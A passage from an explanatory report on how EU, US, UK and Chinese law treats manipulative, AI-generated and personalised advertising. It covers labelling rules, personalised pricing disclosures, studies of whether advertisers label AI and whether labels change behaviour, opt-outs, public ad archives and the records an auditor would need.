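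A compulsive shoe buyer is a borderline case. One pair does her little harm, but a shop that sells her a pair every payday could cost her thousands, and the Act's introduction recognises that harm can build up over time. A lawyer would have to argue either that her compulsion is a disability or that showing her the shoes at 1 a.m. is a manipulative technique.

The Act refers to the "objective" or the "effect" of a system, so not meaning to distort anyone's behaviour does not by itself excuse a company. The word "purposefully" still leaves room for dispute about software that found a manipulative technique by itself. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

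The older directive on unfair practices has a lower threshold. It bans aggressive selling, and a court must consider, among other things, whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. This fits the widow who sees an alarm company's advertisement soon after her husband's death. A court could find that the company broke this law even if she suffered no significant harm, as long as the pressure was likely to make her buy something she wouldn't otherwise have bought.

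US law has no equivalent ban on manipulation. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has used its powers mainly against deceptive design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

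The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design, unfair personalisation and problems with influencer marketing. It planned to publish a proposal at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies won't have to comply with it for some years.

### Which advertisements need an AI label?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required labels on some advertisements made with AI. Advertisers and the companies that make the AI tools they use have different duties. Toolmakers must put a machine-readable mark in the text, pictures, audio and video their tools generate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave makers of tools on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply.

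Advertisers must put a visible label on deepfakes, and a hidden mark isn't enough. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, a picture, video or recording counts as a deepfake if it closely resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. It doesn't have to imitate a real person, and the advertiser's intention doesn't matter. If children or elderly people are likely to see the advertisement, it may be enough that it would fool them.

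| Advertisement | Deepfake under the guidelines? |
|---|---|
| A realistic synthetic influencer tests a real product | Yes |
| A generated picture makes a product look better than it is | Yes |
| A real car appears in front of a generated background, with nothing misleading about the car | No |
| Generated mice argue about the best cheese | No |

The flattering product picture would be illegal even with a label, because it would still mislead buyers. Surf Excel would probably have to label a photorealistic picture of the family at the picnic, since the people in it could exist, but probably not a cartoon of them.

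The guidelines treat text more leniently, exempting advertising copy and product descriptions unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. "Eco-Friendly Cleaning" is a sustainability claim, so Alice's advertisement might need a label for its text as well as its picture.

The seller could avoid labelling the text by having a person review it and taking editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to check the facts, not just the spelling. If a model makes substantial changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. A company could therefore lose the exemption if it had one advertisement approved and then let a model rewrite it for 256 groups.

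Tailoring a message to one person may create a loophole, because the rule covers only published text, meaning text that a fairly large number of unrelated people can read. A Facebook post for everybody who resembles Alice would count as published, but a message that a model wrote for her alone might not, even though she is less likely to hear from other people that its claims are false. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

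The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are exposed to software that recognises emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. A shop would have to put up a notice if it used a screen that analyses customers' expressions, but this rule would not require an app to tell users that it infers sadness from what they type or click.

Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land (2026). Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026.

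New York's law is narrower. Since 9 June 2026, advertisers have had to disclose synthetic performers, meaning generated people who look real but aren't recognisable as any particular person. The duty applies only if the advertiser actually knows the advertisement contains one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is very little for a company that spends millions on a campaign.

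### Personalised prices

New York also has the best-known disclosure law on personalised pricing. Since November 2025, a shop that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm has had to state next to the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A retail trade association had sued, arguing that the law violated retailers' freedom of speech and would attach a warning even to popular discounts, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

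Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell customers when they have personalised a price automatically. Neither law requires sellers to reveal what other people pay. A customer who sees EcoClean for $22 would learn that her data affected the price, but not that her neighbour could buy it for $18.

Neither law requires a price disclosure from a shop that charges everybody the same but shows wealthy customers the expensive products first.

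### Britain and China

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, and its consumer law still resembles the EU's. Since April 2025, its competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair practices without going to court first. The UK has no general requirement to label AI in advertisements. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulator, considers whether an advertisement misleads people, however it was made.

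China requires more labels. Since September 2025, its rules have required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and hidden marks in the files. Its personal information law also requires companies that use automated marketing to offer people either an option that doesn't rely on their personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. The law also prohibits unreasonable differences in price. India requires labels on some advertisements too, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026).

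### Do advertisers use the labels?

Few advertisers mention AI in their copy. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports on a study by Resemble AI. In September 2026 the company searched Meta's public advertisement archive for 509 brands and ran 37,768 pictures and videos through its detection software. The software flagged 3,379 of them (8.9%) as generated or manipulated by AI, and only two of those appeared with advertisement text that mentioned AI.

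Resemble AI sells the software that produced this result, so it benefits if undisclosed AI looks like a big problem. Detection software also makes mistakes. Wrongly flagging 3% of about 35,000 genuine files would produce 1,050 false alarms, nearly a third of the total. That would still leave more than 2,000 files with no disclosure in the text.

The count doesn't show how many advertisers broke the law. About 70% of the flagged files looked like real photographs or footage, and 46% showed a person, but a real product in front of a generated background needs no label in the EU. The researchers couldn't establish where most of the advertisements had run, so those advertisements may not have been subject to EU or New York law. The researchers also counted mentions only in the advertiser's text, so they would have missed any label that Meta had added.

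Resemble AI checked 971 files for provenance metadata, which records how a file was made, and found none. Advertisers may have left it out, or a platform may have removed it when processing the upload. Resemble AI ran the check before the December deadline for older AI tools, so repeating it in 2027 would better test the EU's marking rule.

Platforms have begun to label AI-generated ads themselves. In July 2026, Google announced that it would use SynthID, its watermarking technology, to detect and label AI-generated content in ads (Hutchinson, 2026, *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads*). The same month, Meta updated its tags to cover material made with other companies' AI tools as well as its own (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads*). Automatic labels help when an advertiser forgets to disclose AI use, but a watermark detector can't identify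 an AI-generated picture that never had the watermark.

An advertiser may not know it has used AI. The outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement that showed a bicycle with two sets of handlebars. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* reports that REI blamed AI features that Meta had automatically enrolled it in. Other advertisers said bugs had switched on features that should have been off. New York's law wouldn't require a company to disclose a synthetic performer it didn't know about.

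The industry's own standard resembles the EU's. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, published a framework in January 2026 that asks for a visible label only where AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about authenticity, identity or representation. It adds that a label doesn't excuse an advertisement that is deceptive in other ways, which it describes as a matter of compliance with existing law (IAB, 2026). According to Digiday's *The ad industry has an AI label problem*, the framework also requires every advertisement to carry provenance metadata so that platforms can add labels.

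Many professionals don't yet share these priorities. Advertiser Perceptions (2026) asked 303 of them when disclosing AI mattered most. Only 40% chose advertisements with AI-generated people or voices, the main case that both New York and the trade association want labelled. Just 17% thought advertisers should always disclose AI.

### Do labels change what people do?

An AI label shows people that an advertisement was made with AI, which may help if they would otherwise trust a customer who doesn't exist. It doesn't correct false claims or explain why they are seeing a particular version of the advertisement.

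Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford tested AI labels on political messages in 2025. They gave about 1,600 Americans a message about a policy and told some of them that an AI had written it. Nearly all of these participants believed the label, but the message changed their opinions about as much as it did without the label. That is reasonable if people judge an argument by its content, but it also means that a label offers little protection against a misleading argument.

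Labels may matter more for realistic pictures and videos, where people rely on what they see. Lazarov (2026), in *Your world, Your ads*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, cites earlier research in which disclosure made deepfake advertisements less persuasive. In her own experiment, she showed 133 people deepfake advertisements for an unfamiliar brand and varied whether they were aware of deepfakes and whether the advertisement matched their stated preferences.

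People who were more aware of deepfakes found the advertisements less realistic. Those who found them less realistic tended to have a stronger sense that they were false, and so less interest in buying. Tailoring the advertisements had no detectable effect on interest in buying, but with roughly 33 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It tested general awareness of deepfakes rather than labels, so it suggests that teaching people about deepfakes might help but doesn't show that labelling each advertisement would.

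If labels put buyers off, advertisers who comply are at a disadvantage. Suppose two shops use synthetic customers in their videos, and a label would reduce each shop's sales by 10%. If only one shop labels its videos, it loses those sales and the other may gain some of them. A $1,000 fine will hardly deter a large company, so the label would work only if platforms applied it to both shops.

Another risk is that viewers assume an unlabelled advertisement is genuine. When labels are as rare as in Resemble AI's sample, the lack of one is almost no evidence that an advertisement is genuine.

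A label about tailoring would address manipulation more directly than one about AI. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to tell users the main criteria used to show them an advertisement and how to change those criteria. A user might learn that the advertiser wanted to reach women aged 25 to 34 who like travel. But the rule concerns how the platform chose the audience, and it doesn't clearly require an explanation of why a model generated an advertisement presenting the detergent as affordable for one of those women and as luxurious for another.

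### Do people opt out?

People rarely opt out when they have to find the setting themselves. In a 2020 paper, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du studied AdChoices, the US advertising industry's opt-out programme. Only 0.23% of the advertisements shown went to users who had opted out, although surveys consistently found that many more people disliked personalised advertising.

The result is very different when people have to make a choice. Since 2021 Apple has required apps on its phones to ask before they track users across other companies' apps and websites, and in early measurements most people refused. The low use of AdChoices is therefore poor evidence that people are happy to be tracked. Many had probably never heard of it or didn't think it was worth the trouble.

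Companies also don't always respect an opt-out. California's attorney general accused the health website Healthline of continuing to share data with advertising companies after readers had opted out. The data included article titles, some of which suggested that the reader had just received a serious diagnosis. In July 2025, Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million. Readers couldn't have noticed the problem from the page, since the opt-out form seemed to work.

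In 2025, Consumer Reports tested whether online retailers honoured opt-out requests. Its testers sent requests to 40 retailers and then checked whether those retailers' advertisements followed them to other sites. About 30% of the retailers appeared to ignore the request. The test could have missed others that shared the testers' data but didn't show them an advertisement.

Even an opt-out that works may allow advertisers to tailor ads to the current page or chat, and it doesn't stop false deadlines or invented testimonials shown to everybody. The people most exposed to manipulation may be the least likely to opt out, because someone who is exhausted or in financial trouble has more urgent things to do than look for a privacy setting.

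### What public archives show

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms in the EU to keep each advertisement in a public archive for a year after it last appeared. The archive must show the advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria for selecting or excluding groups, and how many people it reached in each country.

Archives like these let outsiders find problems on a large scale. A study published by the Social Science Research Council collected 350,549 Facebook and 2,073 Google advertisements for health products, launched between 2023 and 2026. The Facebook ones had a total EU reach of almost 878 million, an average of about 2,500 each. Many impersonated doctors or celebrities. Health authorities had flagged a fifth of the products on the researchers' list as illegal or dangerous.

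Archive coverage is much more limited outside the EU. Meta removes ordinary commercial advertisements from its US archive once they stop running, so an advertisement that made a false claim for one weekend could be gone from the archive by Monday.

Some platforms haven't met the EU's requirements either. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its advertising archive lacked essential information, such as the content of advertisements and who had paid for them. On the same day it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show advertisements in full and make its archive easier to search.

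Tailored advertising makes these archives less useful, even when they are complete. If a campaign has 2,000 versions of one advertisement and the archive stores only one, nobody can use it to read the other 1,999. If the archive stores them all, a researcher can compare the wording, but the listed targeting criteria may be the same for every version. "Women aged 25 to 34 in France" wouldn't reveal that the software sent one version to people it had classed as anxious.

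The archives also leave out messages that don't pass through a platform. The online retailer that generated nearly 2.7 million notifications sent them directly to customers' phones, so they would not appear in an advertisement archive.

Publishing every personalised ad in full could compromise customers' privacy. An entry that included the greeting "Hey Alice!" and the reasons for the ad's wording could reveal a real customer's name, income and mood. Even without the name, a version shown to only three people might identify them. The public could instead see the versions shown to large groups, while regulators and approved researchers examined the rest under strict conditions.

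### What an auditor would need

An auditor who wants to know whether a system exploits people has to connect the wording of each version with who saw it and what happened next. That would require records of:

- The traits or segment the system used, including guesses, and where they came from.
- The instructions to the model, the versions it wrote and the reasons the software chose one over the others.
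- The goal that the software was trying to maximise, such as clicks or sales.
- The facts the model received about the product, and who approved the result.
- When each version ran and how many people in each segment saw it.
- Later returns, cancellations and complaints, broken down in the same way.

The versions that the company rejected also matter, because they could show that it was looking for lines that compulsive buyers can't resist, or that a safeguard worked. For instance, the company might have dropped "Sale ends tonight" because the sale wasn't ending.

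An auditor should also be able to run the system with invented customers who differ in only one trait, because a company could leave something out of its records. Suppose the auditor creates 500 profiles with signs of money trouble and 500 without. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second see a sofa's weekly price without the total, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 profiles in each group, the same difference could easily be due to chance.

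The Digital Services Act provides part of this access. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study certain risks to society. But a shop that tailors advertisements on its own website usually falls outside these rules, and a platform may lack the advertiser's data on returns and the instructions the advertiser gave its model.

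A regulator can already collect advertisements automatically. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority says it gathered 16,000 with its Active Ad Monitoring system to study how advertisers use the term "AI". Such a system could find every advertisement that calls a detergent "eco-friendly". But the regulator would need the seller's data to find out whether the version that appeals to anxiety sells mainly to anxious people who later regret buying the detergent.
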